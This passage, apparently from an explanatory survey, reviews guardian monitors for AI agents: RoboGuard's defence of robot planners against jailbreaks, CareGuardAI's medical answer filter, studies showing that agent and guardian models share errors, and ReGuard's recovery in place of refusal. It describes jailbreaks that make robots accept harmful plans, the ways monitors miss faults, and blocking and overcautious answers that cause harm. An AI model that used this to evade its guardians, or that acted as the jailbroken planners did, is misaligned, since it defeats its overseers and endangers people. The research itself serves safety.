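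The test favoured guardians that work from written policy, because every attack aimed to violate at least one rule that the researchers had extracted. It therefore doesn't measure hazards that no policy mentions. When ShieldAgent supervised a working agent and gave it feedback, the share of successful tasks in the code repository that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%, though almost half still broke a rule.

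### Robots and medical advice

Language models also plan robots' movements, and a monitor for such a planner has to account for the situation as well as distances. A robot that drives to a door is usually harmless, but not if it blocks an emergency exit during a fire.

RoboGuard divides this work between a language model and a conventional program. Its designers give it general rules, such as not harming people. The language model reads the robot's map of the objects and people around it and turns the rules into specific constraints, such as staying out of the region where a person is standing. The conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these constraints and replaces the plan if it breaks them. This second step has been proven correct, so RoboGuard's errors come from missing or wrong constraints.

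*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tested RoboGuard with harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In simulation, the strongest jailbreak made the unprotected robot accept 92.3% of the harmful plans. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could read its internal state, and all the safe tasks still succeeded. On a real wheeled robot, the jailbreak worked for all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and for none with it. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, but a guardian that wrongly blocked one safe task in twenty would still allow all ten about 60% of the time.

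RoboGuard and the planner both use GPT-4o and the same map, but RoboGuard's model never receives the user's message, so a prompt that misleads the planner doesn't reach it. Independence limits what most physical monitors can observe, whereas RoboGuard is protected by not seeing the message, because the message carries the fault. Withholding it doesn't help when a person is missing from the shared map or when GPT-4o lacks the relevant knowledge. In some of the simulated failures, RoboGuard did not recognise that a hammer could serve as a weapon.

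The guardian also needs to reason step by step. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped RoboGuard's model from doing so, the share of attacks that succeeded in an office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Patients leave out important facts when they question medical chatbots, and a guardian that reads only the same short question will miss them too. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a small model first ask the patient multiple-choice questions, for instance about pregnancy or the severity of symptoms. A larger model then writes an answer, and a third model scores it separately for clinical risk and for invented or unsupported claims. The system releases the answer only if both scores are low, and otherwise revises or blocks it. The process takes 13.8 seconds on average. Questioning the patient is probably a more valuable source of independence than using three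 different models, because it brings in new evidence. *Medical Agent Controller* (Racine, Marquet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar controller that intercepts unsafe recommendations from medical chatbots.

Nasarian and colleagues' leading example shows how hard it is to define a false alarm in medicine. A woman six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unprotected model tells her to consult her doctor and adds that doctors may recommend low doses to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The researchers rate this answer as high-risk because the model has no other information about her. The protected system refers her to her doctor without mentioning low doses. This is more cautious, but a woman at risk would not learn that her doctor might recommend aspirin.

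### When agent and guardian share blind spots

The simplest guardian is a second request asking the agent's own model whether the action is safe, but it is also the least independent. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge the same action differently when the conversation presents it as their own. The bias was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions, where a guardian matters most. This would be a reason to give the guardian the action in a fresh conversation, presented as someone else's work.

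The mathematics experiment on self-monitoring gives another reason for an outside check. The four models rarely detected their own errors, but they readily moved towards a correction when the researchers inserted an expression of doubt. A guardian can supply the error detection that the models lacked.

Models don't always show a bias towards their own text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested judges on written accounts from a Qwen model and found that a judge with the same weights gained no more from them than a judge from another family. The task was narrow, and it concerned favouritism. Two models can judge each other's text without bias and still lack the same knowledge.

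#### Measuring how alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

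This matters for a guardian that works out its own answer and objects if the agent's is different. Suppose the guardian also gets half of the agent's missed questions wrong. If they give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the guardian approves 30% of the agent's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would approve about 17%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were. Buying the guardian from a different company than the agent therefore reduces the correlation between their errors only slightly.

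Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the simplest version of κ, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose an agent and its guardian are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, and the guardian is wrong on 55% of the questions the agent gets wrong instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chooses and how probable it considers each option.

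One study found that similarity increased with capability across 130 models, even among models from different developers. Nine models also judged the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

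Both studies used exam-style questions and models from early 2025 or before, so they don't measure the miss rate of a guardian that checks tool calls. Checking an action can be much easier than carrying it out, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. A guardian doesn't have to know how to repair a server to notice that nobody has approved a deletion. But the trend is unfavourable, since companies will want to use the strongest models as both agents and guardians.

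The results also weaken an argument for stacking guardians. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) recommends checks at several points, including prompts, plans, tool calls and results. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. But if every layer is a similar language model, the layers will miss many of the same problems. A fixed rule or a check of the access log is more likely to catch those problems than another such model. Nuclear regulators prefer one shutdown system that measures temperature and another that measures pressure for the same reason.

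### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Most guardians for software agents respond to danger by blocking the call. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that blocking is not always safe. If an agent driving a car refuses to steer towards a gap between two obstacles, the car will hit one of them. Likewise, in the database example, if the guardian blocks every deletion and the disk fills up, the server may stop accepting orders.

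Pandya and colleagues built a guardian called ReGuard using an idea from control theory. Like a safety filter for an aircraft, it checks whether a safe way forward will still exist after an action, rather than whether the action looks harmful. If no safe way will remain, it replaces the action with one that keeps a way open. Unlike earlier safety filters, it works from the same text descriptions that the language model reads. The researchers trained ReGuard, itself a small language model, by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it according to how close the situation came to failure.

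A shopping task shows why looking one step ahead isn't enough. A cart contains seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. Every removal lowers the total, so each one looks harmless. An unprotected agent used some of its removals on cheap items and ended at $118.98. ReGuard left two items totaling $40.94.

ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with four or five for the unprotected agents. GPT-4o also stayed within it for seven, with no special training. For ordinary tasks like this one, a strong general model may already be able to recover.

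The gap was larger in simulated driving, where ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. A guardian with access to the simulation's exact state reached 85%, so ReGuard did only slightly worse by working from text. However, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed.

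Pandya and colleagues also tested a conventional guardian, which predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash, and paired it with a separately trained recovery policy. This brought little improvement because the alarm came too late for the car to steer away. The detector and the recovery policy have to match. Used alone, the conventional guardian had the lowest crash rate of all, but only because the simulation ended when it refused to act, whereas a moving car would have kept going.

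The method needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of actions, and Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks companies give to agents don't have one. Engineers can still write a recovery by hand for the dangers they foresee. For example, when the agent tries to delete "orders_old", the guardian could instead move the database to slower storage. This frees space on the disk, keeps the data available to the billing program, and lets a person decide later whether to delete the database.
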